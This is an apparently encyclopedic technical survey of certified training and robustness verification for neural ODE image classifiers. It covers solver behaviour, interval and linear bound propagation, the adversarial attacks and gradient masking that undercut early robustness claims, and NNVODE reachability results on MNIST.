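# Certified training and robustness verification of neural ODE classifiers

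## Neural ODE classifiers, their solvers and the meaning of a certificate

A neural ODE classifier is an image classifier that computes part of its answer by solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE), an equation for how fast a quantity changes at each moment. An ordinary deep network passes an image through a fixed stack of layers. A neural ODE classifier replaces much of that stack with one small neural network, which computes a rate of change, and a numerical solver, which uses that rate to update a starting state in steps until an end time. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design.

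Like other image classifiers, these models can fail on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the predicted label. Testing many such changes may reveal adversarial examples, but it can't prove that there are none. Robustness verification tries to prove mathematically that no change within a stated limit alters the label of a given image. Such a proof is called a certificate. Certified training adjusts a network's weights so that these proofs succeed more often. Both have a large literature for ordinary networks. Neural ODEs add a difficulty, because the solver may carry out a different sequence of calculations for each image, and a proof has to cover all of these sequences.

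### The neural ODE block

The layer that contains the differential equation is the neural ODE block. It takes an input z(0) and returns

z(T) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵀ g(z(t), t) dt.

The vector z(t) is the state of the block at time t. The dynamics network g is an ordinary neural network that outputs the rate of change of the state. Its weights stay the same from time 0 to the end time T, which the designer fixes in advance.

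In an image classifier, the block usually sits between an encoder and an output layer. In *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023) built a small example for MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The encoder has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each is followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder outputs 32 grids of 4 by 4 numbers, and these 512 numbers are z(0). The block runs to T = 1 with a dynamics network of two more convolutional layers, which receive the time t as an extra input channel. The classifier averages each of the 32 grids, and a linear layer converts the averages into ten scores, or logits, one per digit. The digit with the highest logit is the predicted label.

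Neural ODEs grew out of residual networks, in which each layer adds a learned correction to its input. Euler's method, the simplest ODE solver, treats the rate of change g(z) as constant during a step of length h and so moves from z to z + h·g(z). With h = 1 the result is z + g(z), which is a residual block. Chen and colleagues arrived at the neural ODE by adding more layers and taking smaller steps until the sequence of corrections became a continuous motion. On MNIST, they replaced the six residual blocks of a small network with a neural ODE block. This reduced the parameters from 0.60 million to 0.22 million, and the test error was 0.42%, against 0.41% for the original.

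A residual block and the exact solution of its differential equation are different functions. *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) shows that the difference between them at time 1 is ½·g′(z)·g(z), where g′ is the matrix of derivatives of g and z is the state at some unknown time between 0 and 1, which may differ from one component of the state to another. For example, when g(z) = −z, the exact solution at time 1 is e⁻¹·z(0), or about 0.368·z(0), whereas the residual block returns z(0) − z(0) = 0. The formula gives this difference of 0.368·z(0) when z is the state at about t = 0.31.

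Deep residual networks correspond to neural ODEs less closely than is often suggested. Each layer has its own weights, and *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) shows that the distance between a residual network and its matching neural ODE need not shrink to zero as layers are added, unless the layers vary smoothly with depth.

A neural ODE can also become dependent on the solver used to train it. Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, trained neural ODEs with various fixed step sizes on MNIST, the colour-image dataset CIFAR-10 and synthetic data, then swapped in other solvers at test time. When the training steps were short enough, a more accurate solver left the accuracy unchanged. When they were too long, it made the accuracy drop sharply, because the weights had adapted to the errors of the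 training solver. On one synthetic task, the computed paths of different inputs crossed at a step size of 1/8, which exact solutions of such an equation cannot do, but stayed apart at 1/256. A certificate should therefore cover the dynamics network together with the solver that runs at inference, since a proof about the differential equation alone may not apply to the deployed classifier.

### Fixed and adaptive steps

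The order p of a solver measures how quickly its error falls as the steps get shorter. For small h, a method of order p makes an error of at most c·h^(p+1) in a single step, for some constant c, a standard bound that *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (2020) takes from the numerical literature. Halving the step therefore cuts the one-step error to about a quarter for Euler's method, which has order 1, and to about one sixty-fourth for a method of order 5. Higher-order methods need several evaluations of g in each step, which they combine in a weighted average.

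A fixed-step solver uses the same h throughout. Its sequence of operations is identical for all images, so it unrolls into an ordinary discrete network whose layers share weights. An adaptive solver sets each step size from an estimate of its own error. It computes the next state twice, with two methods of different order, and compares the results. In the notation of Zeqiri and colleagues, the normalized error is

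δ = ‖(ẑ¹ − ẑ²)/τ‖₁,

where ẑ¹ and ẑ² are the two proposals for the next state, τ is the error tolerance and the norm adds up absolute values over all components. If δ is at most 1, the solver accepts the step. If δ exceeds 1, it discards the step and tries again from the same point. In both cases it changes the step size from h to h·δ^(−1/p).

The exponent follows from the method's order. The widely used Dormand–Prince method compares a fourth-order result with a fifth-order one, and their difference shrinks roughly as h⁵, so p is 5. A normalized error of 32 therefore means the step was too long by a factor of 32^(1/5) = 2, and the solver halves it. If the normalized error is 1/32, the solver doubles the step. Practical controllers are more cautious. The typical settings listed in *On Neural Differential Equations* (Kidger, 2022) include a safety factor of 0.9 on each new step size and limits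 that keep any one update from enlarging the step more than tenfold or cutting it to less than a fifth.

The solver compares its tolerance with the difference between the two methods, which *Neural network-enhanced integrators for simulating ordinary differential equations* (2025) describes as an asymptotic estimate of the less precise method's error. Because this estimate is not a guaranteed bound, a solver can meet its tolerance at every step without any proof that the final state is close to the exact solution.

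The equation with g(z) = −z shows how the step size depends on the input. One step of Euler's method gives (1 − h)·z, and one step of Heun's method, a second-order scheme, gives (1 − h + h²/2)·z. The two differ by h²·|z|/2. With a tolerance of 0.005 and a first step of h = 0.5, the input z = 1 gives δ = 25, so the solver retries with h = 0.5·25^(−1/2) = 0.1. The input z = 0.25 gives δ = 6.25 and a retry with h = 0.2. Inputs between 0.25 and 1 lead to every step size between 0.1 and 0.2. Standard bounding methods need one fixed sequence of operations, so they cannot bound an adaptive solver's output over a whole region of inputs.

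### What a certificate asserts

Write f(x) for the logits that the classifier computes for an image x, and y for the correct class. The classifier is robust at x with perturbation radius ε if

f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) > 0 for every other class i and every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The norm defines how the size of a change is measured. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a radius of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, lets all 784 pixels of an MNIST image change by up to 0.1 at once. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so its radius limits the combined change across all pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an l2 norm of 0.1·√784 = 2.8. Radii in the two norms are therefore not directly comparable. An l-infinity certificate of radius 0.1 covers every change with an l2 norm of up to 0.1, but an l2 certificate would need a radius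 of 2.8 to cover the l-infinity region.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) points out that deciding exactly whether a network is robust at an image is NP-hard. No known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases, so researchers use two complementary approaches.

An attack searches the allowed region for an altered image that the network misclassifies. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the region. It repeatedly moves each pixel a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classification loss, and after each step it projects the image back into the region. Zeqiri and colleagues ran 200 steps per image. Finding a misclassified image proves that the network is not robust in that region, but failing to find one does not prove that it is robust. Adversarial accuracy is the share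 of test images that the network classifies correctly and still classifies correctly under a given attack.

A verifier computes a lower bound on each difference f_y − f_i that holds over the entire region. If all these bounds are positive, the image is certified. If any bound is negative, the network may be vulnerable in that region, or the bound may just be loose. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies.

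Every certified image is robust, and every robust image survives every attack. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and adversarial accuracy is an upper bound. Suppose a network classifies 960 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack breaks 60 of those and a verifier certifies 840. The robust accuracy then lies between 84% and 90%, and the remaining 60 images are undecided. A better attack or verifier can narrow this gap without any change to the network. The range is valid only if the attack and the verifier are applied to the same function. If the attack uses an adaptive solver while the proof concerns the exact solution of the ODE, the robust accuracy of either function may lie outside the range.

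### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Most verifiers that scale to image networks obtain their lower bounds by propagation, starting from the region of allowed images and computing, layer by layer, which values the neurons can take.

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. Kaulen and colleagues describe the procedure using the centre and half-width of the box these bounds form. A linear layer with weights W and offset b maps a box with centre c and half-width r to a box with centre W·c + b and half-width |W|·r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The same rule covers convolutions because they are linear. ReLU never decreases, so its output bounds are found by applying it to the lower and upper bounds separately. The procedure needs about two matrix products per layer, compared with one for an ordinary pass.

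Intervals are cheap because they contain no information about how neurons depend on one another. In a solver step that omission is costly. Consider one Euler step of length 0.5 for g(z) = −z,

z′ = z + 0.5·g(z),

with z anywhere in [−1, 1]. Interval propagation finds that g(z) lies in [−1, 1] and 0.5·g(z) in [−0.5, 0.5], and adds the two ranges to get [−1.5, 1.5]. The extreme value 1.5 would require z = 1 and g(z) = 1 together, although g(1) is −1. In truth z′ = 0.5·z, and the range is [−0.5, 0.5]. A second step multiplies the interval by 1.5 again, while the true range halves again.

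| Euler steps | True range | Interval bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| 2 | [−0.25, 0.25] | [−2.25, 2.25] | [−0.25, 0.25] |
| 10 | about ±0.001 | about ±57.7 | about ±0.001 |

After two steps the interval is nine times too wide, and every further step triples that factor. Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, call this accumulation of over-approximation errors the wrapping effect. One could simplify this formula to 0.5·z before computing any interval, but a dynamics network with many ReLUs does not simplify that way.

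Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence. For each neuron, it stores a lower and an upper bound, each a linear function of the previous layer's neurons. To bound an output, the verifier replaces each neuron by its linear bounds and repeats this layer by layer until only the input variables remain. It inserts the input ranges only at the end. Here, substitution gives z″ = z′ − 0.5·z′ = 0.5·z′ = 0.25·z, so for z in [−1, 1] the bounds on z″ are exactly [−0.25, 0.25].

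These two Euler steps run from time 0 to time 1, where the exact solution has the range [−0.368, 0.368]. The perfectly tight bound on the solver's output therefore does not contain the differential equation's output range.

The linear method is exact in the example because every operation is linear, but ReLUs can make it approximate. Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies between l and u. If u ≤ 0 the ReLU always returns zero, and if l ≥ 0 it returns its input, so it is linear over the range in both cases. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is called unstable and has a kink inside the range, so the verifier encloses it between two lines. The upper line, u·(x − l)/(u − l), joins the end points. The lower line is λ·x, where any slope λ between 0 and 1 is valid. A common choice is the slope that minimizes the area between the lines, which is λ = 1 if u ≥ −l and λ = 0 otherwise.

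The smallest-area rule can give loose bounds. Suppose the dynamics are instead g(z) = −ReLU(z), so that z′ = z − 0.5·ReLU(z), again with z in [−1, 1]. The true range is [−1, 0.5] after one step and [−1, 0.25] after two, while intervals give [−1.5, 1] and then [−2, 1]. In the first step the rule selects λ = 1, and the linear bounds 0.75·z − 0.25 ≤ z′ ≤ 0.5·z reproduce the true range. In the second step the ReLU's input lies in [−1, 0.5] and the rule selects λ = 0. This gives z″ ≤ z′ ≤ 0.5·z, so the upper bound is 0.5, twice the correct value. With λ = 1 it would have been z″ ≤ 0.5·z′ ≤ 0.25·z, which gives the exact value. To guard against such cases, Zeqiri and colleagues run the linear method with the smallest-area rule, with λ = 0 everywhere and with λ = 1 everywhere, and also compute interval bounds. They keep the tightest result for each neuron.

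### Training for the proof

Even a tight bounding method may fail to certify a network that is sensitive to small input changes, or whose weights make the bounds very loose. Robust training therefore minimizes the average worst-case loss within the perturbation radius around each training image, instead of the average loss on the images themselves. Computing the worst-case loss exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so adversarial training substitutes the loss at the point a PGD attack finds, which is a lower bound, and certified training uses an upper bound.

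The construction relies on the form of the cross-entropy loss,

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(f_i − f_y)), summed over all classes i other than y,

which rises whenever a difference f_i − f_y rises. Inserting an upper bound for each difference gives an upper bound on the loss at every point of the region at once. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, did this with interval bounds, setting the logit of the true class to its lower bound and all other logits to their upper bounds. There is a direct link from this loss to the certificate. If the bounded loss of an image falls below ln 2, about 0.69, each exponential in the sum is below 1, so every difference f_y − f_i is positive throughout the region and the proof is complete.

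At the start of training, the bounds are so loose that this loss does little to guide training. Gowal and colleagues therefore minimized a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the bounded loss, starting with all the weight on the ordinary loss and gradually shifting it to the bounded loss. They also raised the training radius ε_t slowly from zero, and found that training with ε_t above the radius used in the final test can give networks that generalize better.

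The leading methods of 2026 still train with intervals, the looser of the two kinds of bound, and Kaulen and colleagues call their success perhaps surprising. Networks trained this way usually have much lower ordinary accuracy than conventionally trained ones. Some newer methods relax the training objective. SABR, for example, propagates only a smaller box around a point found by an attack. Its training loss is then no longer a true upper bound, so the guarantee comes entirely from the verifier that checks the finished network.

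A drawback of interval training for neural ODE blocks is that the box can never shrink inside the block, whatever the dynamics network g computes. Each solver step adds a multiple of g to the current state, and interval propagation adds the widths of the two ranges. With g(z) = w·z and step size h = 0.5, each Euler step multiplies the width by 1 + 0.5·|w|. This factor is 1.5 for an expanding block with w = 1 and also for a contracting block with w = −1, which pulls neighbouring inputs together. The bound is tightest at w = 0, where the block leaves its input unchanged.

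## Claims of built-in robustness from 2019 on, and the attacks that tested them

Early studies suggested that neural ODE classifiers resist adversarial images without special training. In *On the robustness to adversarial examples of neural ODE image classifiers*, Carrara, Falchi and Amato (2019) described them as natively more robust than residual networks. In *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Yan, Du and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion and offered a theoretical reason for it.

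Yan and colleagues compared neural ODE classifiers with convolutional networks of about the same size that had residual blocks in place of the ODE block. They first attacked both with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel once, by the full radius, in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST with radius 0.3, the neural ODE kept 42.1% accuracy and the convolutional network 24.0%, counting only images that each had classified correctly before the attack. The team then added noisy images to the training data and used the stronger PGD attack. On MNIST at radius 0.2, the neural ODE kept 64.7% accuracy and the convolutional network 32.9%, but on a ten-class subset of ImageNet the figures were 12.3% and 11.2%.

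### Trajectories that never cross

The theoretical argument for robustness starts from the standard theorem that trajectories from different initial states never meet if g is continuous in time and has a finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose the state is a single number, and a clean image starts at 0 between two neighbours at −0.1 and 0.1. A perturbed image that starts at 0.05 then stays between the neighbours' trajectories, so the gap between those trajectories at time T limits how far the output can move.

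The theorem puts no limit on that gap. With g(z) = 5z, trajectories never cross, yet every distance between them grows by a factor of e⁵, about 148, by time 1. Grönwall's inequality, which Yan and colleagues also cite, limits the growth to a factor of e^(LT), where L is the Lipschitz constant of g. A residual block z + g(z) with the same g stretches distances by at most 1 + L, which is never more than e^L, so in the worst case the neural ODE has no advantage over its discrete counterpart.

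A trajectory is a curve in a space with one dimension for each component of the state and one for time, so two trajectories can enclose a third only when the state is a single number and that space is a plane. In the MNIST block described earlier, the state has 512 components, and a perturbed trajectory can go around its neighbours. Enclosing it would take a whole sphere of neighbouring starting points, and the dynamics can stretch that sphere into a long, thin shape without any two trajectories crossing.

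### Steady states and stable equilibria

Yan and colleagues therefore added a training penalty, in a design they called the time-invariant steady neural ODE (TisODE). It removes t from the inputs of g, so the rate of change depends only on the state. Consider a perturbed input that happens to equal z(T′), a state the clean trajectory reaches at time T′. Its trajectory follows the clean one with a head start of T′, and at time T the two differ by z(T + T′) − z(T). This is the displacement of the clean trajectory after time T. TisODE keeps it small by penalizing

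L_ss = Σ ‖∫ |g(zᵢ(t))| dt‖, with the integral from T to 2T and the sum over training images i.

The penalty is small when every clean trajectory has almost stopped by time T. However, the derivation covers only perturbed states that lie on the clean trajectory, a single curve in a space of hundreds of dimensions. A clean state at rest at z = 0 under g(z) = 5z incurs no penalty, although its distance from neighbouring states grows 148-fold. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, pointed to the simpler case g = 0, which satisfies the TisODE constraint perfectly and leaves every perturbation unchanged. The measured gains were small. Under PGD on MNIST, TisODE raised the accuracy of the plain neural ODE from 64.7% to 67.4% at radius 0.2 and from 13.0% to 13.2% at radius 0.3.

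Kang and colleagues tried to make the dynamics shrink perturbations. An equilibrium is a state z* with g(z*) = 0, so a trajectory that starts there stays there. They call an equilibrium Lyapunov-stable if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of g at z*, have negative real parts. Trajectories that start close enough to z* then converge to it.

Their method, SODEF, avoids computing eigenvalues by using a sufficient condition: every diagonal entry of J should be negative, with an absolute value larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The training loss penalizes violations of this condition at the encoder's output for each training image. It also penalizes the speed ‖g(z(0))‖ there, which pulls these outputs towards equilibria. A fixed output layer assigns the classes directions that are as far apart as possible, to keep the equilibria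 of different classes apart.

Kang and colleagues proved that no continuous g can make almost every point of an open region a stable equilibrium, because g would then be zero throughout the region, and so would its Jacobian. Training can therefore only bring images near some equilibria, and the method does not compute how large a perturbation each equilibrium can withstand. The penalty also adds up the rows of J before measuring the violation, so a strongly dominant row can offset one that breaks the condition.

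Negative eigenvalues do not prevent growth over a finite time either. Take two components with

dz₁/dt = −z₁ + 10·z₂ and dz₂/dt = −z₂.

Both eigenvalues are −1 and every trajectory tends to zero. Yet a perturbation of size δ in z₂ grows to about 3.7·δ at time 1, mostly in z₁, and falls below 0.01·δ only by time 10. SODEF's row condition, if it held exactly, would exclude this example, but the eigenvalue condition alone does not.

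Kang and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour images in 100 classes, using AutoAttack, which combines three gradient-based attacks with a random search called Square. At an l2 radius of 0.5, accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.33% with an end time of T = 6 and 78.80% with T = 8. Dynamics that shrink perturbations this strongly also shrink the gradients an attacker needs, so the increase might reflect real robustness or a failing attack. Square works without gradients, but it was too weak here to distinguish between these explanations, because it left 84.52% accuracy on a network without an ODE block, whose accuracy AutoAttack reduced to zero.

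A transfer test on CIFAR-10 suggests that the attack was at least partly failing. SODEF kept 55.59% accuracy under PGD aimed directly at it, but only 34% on adversarial images made for an ordinary residual network. An attacker with full access to SODEF could use those same images, so the direct attack missed many adversarial examples. Kang and colleagues name gradient masking as a possible reason, meaning that adversarial examples exist but following the gradients does not lead the attack to them.

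### Gradient masking by adaptive solvers

In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) studied gradient masking in a defence they designed. Their ODE block splits the state into two parts, x and z, and couples them through a weight matrix W in one direction and −Wᵀ in the other. Without activation functions or damping, this block only rotates the state, so a perturbation keeps its length. For the full block, they proved that small enough input changes cause small output changes at all times. The theorem requires a little damping, which their experiments set to zero, and it gives no bound on how small the input changes must be.

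They built one network (SONet) entirely from such blocks and another (SOBlock) by replacing only the first layer of a residual network with one. Both received standard training on CIFAR-10 and used the adaptive Dormand–Prince solver with a tolerance of 0.1. The comparison network was a ten-layer residual network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The l-infinity radius was 0.031, or about 8/255.

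| Network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| Residual network with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

SOBlock beats adversarial training by a wide margin when judged by PGD alone, and it loses no ordinary accuracy. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which also uses gradients but works on the differences between logits instead of the cross-entropy loss, broke SOBlock on every image. SPSA uses no gradients from the network and estimates a direction from the outputs for randomly altered images. Because it has less information than PGD, it should be the weaker attack, and it was much weaker against the TRADES network. But it was far stronger than PGD against SOBlock, which is the typical sign of gradient masking.

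To find the cause, Huang and colleagues trained networks on a larger base architecture with different solvers and attacked them with PGD. The table shows accuracy after 20 and 1,000 PGD steps.

| Solver | SOBlock | Plain neural ODE |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, fixed step | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, fixed step | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Dormand–Prince, tolerance 0.1 | 71.20% / 63.20% | 42.69% / 13.14% |
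| Dormand–Prince, tolerance 0.001 | 63.87% / 46.20% | 36.19% / 7.75% |

Only the networks with adaptive solvers appeared robust, and with Dormand–Prince they appeared more robust at the looser tolerance. But the fixed-step solvers covered the whole interval in one step of length 1, so the networks also differed in the number of steps, which weakens the comparison. Yan and colleagues measured some accuracy under PGD with ten fixed Euler steps, so adaptive steps cannot explain that result.

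An adaptive solver can mislead PGD in two ways. First, the attacker computes the gradient by working backwards through the solver's steps, and if this calculation treats the step sizes as constants, it misses part of a pixel's effect, because the step sizes also depend on the image. In the earlier example with g(z) = −z, a tolerance of 0.005 and a first trial step of 0.5, the solver retries with h = 0.1/√z, and one Euler step gives z − 0.1·√z. The derivative at z = 1 is 0.95, but an attacker who holds h at 0.1 gets 0.9. This error is harmless with one component, but in a large block all components share one step size, so each affects all the others through h. Ignoring this effect can give some pixels a gradient of the wrong sign, and PGD under the l-infinity norm uses only the signs.

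The output can also jump. With the usual safety factor of 0.9, the same solver barely accepts the first step of 0.5 at z = 0.04, but for a slightly larger z it rejects that step and takes one of 0.45. If it continues with Euler steps and shortens the last one to end at time 1, the output jumps from 0.01045 to 0.01089, about 4%. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump.

Huang and colleagues observed such changes during attacks on a plain neural ODE. With a tolerance of 0.1, the solver took two steps, and the first ended at time 0.262 after one PGD iteration and at 0.244 after 1,000. With a tolerance of 0.001, the number of steps rose from three to four. They did not measure the resulting gradient errors, and CW succeeded with gradients from the same kind of solver, so the gradients were still useful. The cross-entropy loss probably contributed to PGD's failure, since its gradient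 is close to zero when a network is very confident. The evidence for masking is therefore stronger than the evidence that these gradient errors cause it.

### Changing the tolerance at inference

The same sensitivity to the solver can serve as a defence. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*, Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues (2022) trained networks with one solver tolerance and changed it at inference. When the CW attack used the same tolerance as the classifier, raising that tolerance from 0.0001 to 1 cut the attack's success rate on MNIST from 99.7% to 69.7%, while the error on unattacked images rose from 0.5% to 1.2%. On CIFAR-10 the attack always succeeded, but the average change it had to make to an image became about six times larger.

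Next, Carrara and colleagues fixed the attacker's tolerance at 0.001, the training value, and drew the classifier's tolerance at random between 0.00001 and 0.1. At the loose end, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 adversarial images recovered to about 60%, and accuracy on clean images stayed near 90%. Adversarial accuracy probably recovered because CW searches for the smallest change that alters the label, so its images lie just across the decision boundary, where a slightly different calculation can move them back. This protection depends on the attacker not anticipating the change of tolerance, and later attacks target the solver's step sizes directly.

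Other solver settings also affect measured robustness. *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) reports different robust accuracies on MNIST for fourth-order Runge–Kutta methods that differ only in their coefficients. A robustness figure for a neural ODE therefore applies only to the solver and settings used to measure it.

### The defences of 2025

Newer defences use stricter notions of stability. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, train towards contraction, where the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ρt) from the start. This requires the eigenvalues of J + Jᵀ to be sufficiently negative. The two-component example above fails this condition because its J + Jᵀ has an eigenvalue of 8. The method avoids computing Jacobians by penalizing the convolution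 filters directly, which pushes their central weights towards large negative values. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) controls a closely related quantity, the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian, by making the smallest possible change to the weights.

Under PGD with radius 0.03, the contraction penalty raised accuracy from 36% to 66% on MNIST and from 11% to 26% on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, without changing accuracy on clean images. Zakwan and colleagues used fixed Euler steps, which rules out masking by an adaptive solver. The direct attack was also stronger than the transfer attack, the opposite of SODEF's result. On MNIST, accuracy was 64.9% under the direct attack and 89.3% on images made for an unprotected network. Contraction may not be the main cause of the gain, however. The block ran only to T = 0.1 with a target rate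 of ρ = 2, and contraction at that rate guarantees only an 18% reduction in distance. The penalty also does not limit how much the encoder amplifies a perturbation before it reaches the block.

Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) argue in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* that earlier methods stabilize regions that do not match the classifier's decision regions. Their network learns a Lyapunov function for each class, which is zero at the class's equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and predicts the class whose function has the lowest value. One loss term aligns the region where each function is below 1 with the set of states that flow to that class's equilibrium, and another pushes the regions of different classes apart.

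On CIFAR-10 the network reached 91.29% accuracy on clean images. With ε = 8/255 it kept 59.94% under PGD and 58.03% under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. At least 40% of the test images are therefore either misclassified from the start or open to attack, and there are good reasons to doubt that the rest are robust. The same ten-step PGD left an undefended residual network with 52.48% accuracy, whereas the 20-step attack of Huang and colleagues reduced their fixed-step networks to 0% at almost the same radius. Doubling the radius to 16/255 lowered the new network's accuracy under PGD by only 0.57 points, to 59.37%. At that radius Square left 24.91% and AutoAttack 6.84%, so PGD had overstated the robust accuracy by more than 50 points. Adversarially trained networks kept between 12% and 25% under the same AutoAttack test.

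Luo and colleagues also derive a formula for a certified radius around each image. It divides the margin 1 − W, where W is the value of the correct class's Lyapunov function at the start of the trajectory, by the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and of that function. The proof assumes that the alignment loss is zero throughout each region, but training only reduces the loss at sampled points. They leave the case of an approximately minimized loss to future work. All the accuracies they report for the trained network come from attacks and noise tests.

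## Verifying the exact flow of MNIST classifiers, from NNVODE in 2022 to TNODEV in 2026

To prove robustness, a verifier has to account for every output the ODE block can produce from a region of inputs. Control engineers do this for other differential equations with reachability analysis, which computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach from a starting set. For a classifier, the starting set contains every allowed altered version of an image. The classifier is proven robust to those changes if the correct class has the highest logit everywhere in the final set.

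*Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) brought this method to image classifiers with a tool called NNVODE. The tool handles classifiers that mix ODE blocks with ordinary layers, which an earlier method by Gruenbacher and colleagues did not. Its reachable sets are also meant to hold with certainty, rather than only with a chosen probability as in the earlier method. NNVODE later became part of NNV 2.0, a general toolbox for verifying neural networks.

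### Star sets through the discrete layers

NNVODE works through the classifier layer by layer and uses the output set of each layer as the input set of the next. For convolutional and other discrete layers it uses star sets. In the notation of Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, a star set contains all points

x = c + α₁·v₁ + … + α_m·v_m, with P·α ≤ q.

The centre c is a fixed point, the generators v₁ to v_m are fixed directions, and the coefficients α may take any values that satisfy the linear inequalities. For an MNIST image under an l-infinity perturbation, c is the image, and each of the 784 pixels has one generator whose coefficient lies between −ε and ε.

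A linear layer with weights W and offset b turns c into W·c + b and each generator v into W·v. The inequalities stay the same, so this step is exact. The same holds for convolutions and for batch normalization at inference, when it only rescales and shifts its inputs. An unstable ReLU needs an approximation. NNVODE introduces a new coefficient for its output y and requires y to be at least 0, at least the input x, and at most the upper line from linear bound propagation. These inequalities enclose the ReLU in a triangle. Linear bound propagation uses only one lower line for each neuron, whereas a star set keeps both. But finding the smallest possible value of a logit difference then requires solving a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

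NNVODE can also avoid the approximation by splitting the star at each unstable ReLU into one part with negative inputs and one with positive inputs. This can double the number of stars at every such neuron. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used the triangle method in their experiments.

### Why the image classifiers have linear dynamics

If the dynamics network contains nonlinear activations, NNVODE passes the ODE block to CORA, a library for reachability analysis. CORA works with zonotopes, which are star sets whose coefficients vary independently between −1 and 1. In each short time step, it replaces g with a linear approximation and enlarges the zonotope to cover the error. NNVODE assumes the block's activations are smooth, such as tanh, which excludes ReLU.

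Computation time rises quickly with the number of state components. For models of a damped oscillator, the fastest of four zonotope methods took 34 seconds with two components, 146 with three and 441 with four. The other three methods exceeded the two-hour limit with four components. A 12-component model of a cart balancing a pole took 14 minutes. The smallest convolutional MNIST classifier in the same study has 676 components in its ODE block.

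This cost probably explains why all the MNIST classifiers in the study have linear dynamics. Their dynamics networks consist of fully connected layers without activations, so g(z) = A·z + b for some matrix A and vector b. The differential equation then has an exact solution,

z(T) = M·z(0) + k, with M = e^(AT) and k = ∫₀ᵀ e^(A(T−s))·b ds.

The exponential of the matrix AT is the sum I + AT + (AT)²/2 + …, which standard software computes quickly. Once M and k are known, the block is another linear layer, and a star set passes through it without loss. In a cruise-control example, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues needed 0.86 seconds with linear dynamics and 998.7 seconds with nonlinear ones.

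Linear dynamics also remove most of what makes a neural ODE hard to verify. The layer after the block is linear too, with weights W and offset a, so the logits are

W·(M·z(0) + k) + a = (W·M)·z(0) + (W·k + a).

With the exact solution, the block and the output layer are therefore equivalent to a single linear layer. The convolutional classifiers are then ordinary networks with two convolutional layers and one linear layer, which a verifier with no support for differential equations could handle. Their dynamics networks also pass through only ten hidden neurons, so the block can change the difference between two states in at most ten independent directions. Success on these classifiers is weak evidence that the same tools could verify an image classifier with nonlinear dynamics.

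### The original MNIST experiments

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested two kinds of classifier, each in small (S), medium (M) and large (L) versions. FNODE has only fully connected layers around the block, and CNODE has convolutional layers before it. For each radius, they sampled 50 images and let every pixel change. The table shows the share of images proved robust and the average time per image.

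| Classifier | Components in the block | Test accuracy | ε = 0.5/255 | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNODE_S | 10 | 96.95% | 100%, 0.08 s | 98%, 0.11 s | 98%, 0.12 s |
| FNODE_M | 16 | 97.72% | 100%, 0.09 s | 100%, 0.12 s | 98%, 0.21 s |
| FNODE_L | 16 | 97.57% | 100%, 0.11 s | 100%, 0.17 s | 96%, 0.50 s |
| CNODE_S | 676 | 97.06% | 98%, 14.0 s | 96%, 15.8 s | 86%, 17.6 s |
| CNODE_M | 1,690 | 98.11% | 100%, 176.5 s | 100%, 193.8 s | 100%, 293.8 s |
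| CNODE_L | 2,704 | 96.02% | 100%, 1,064 s | 100%, 1,089 s | 100%, 1,736 s |

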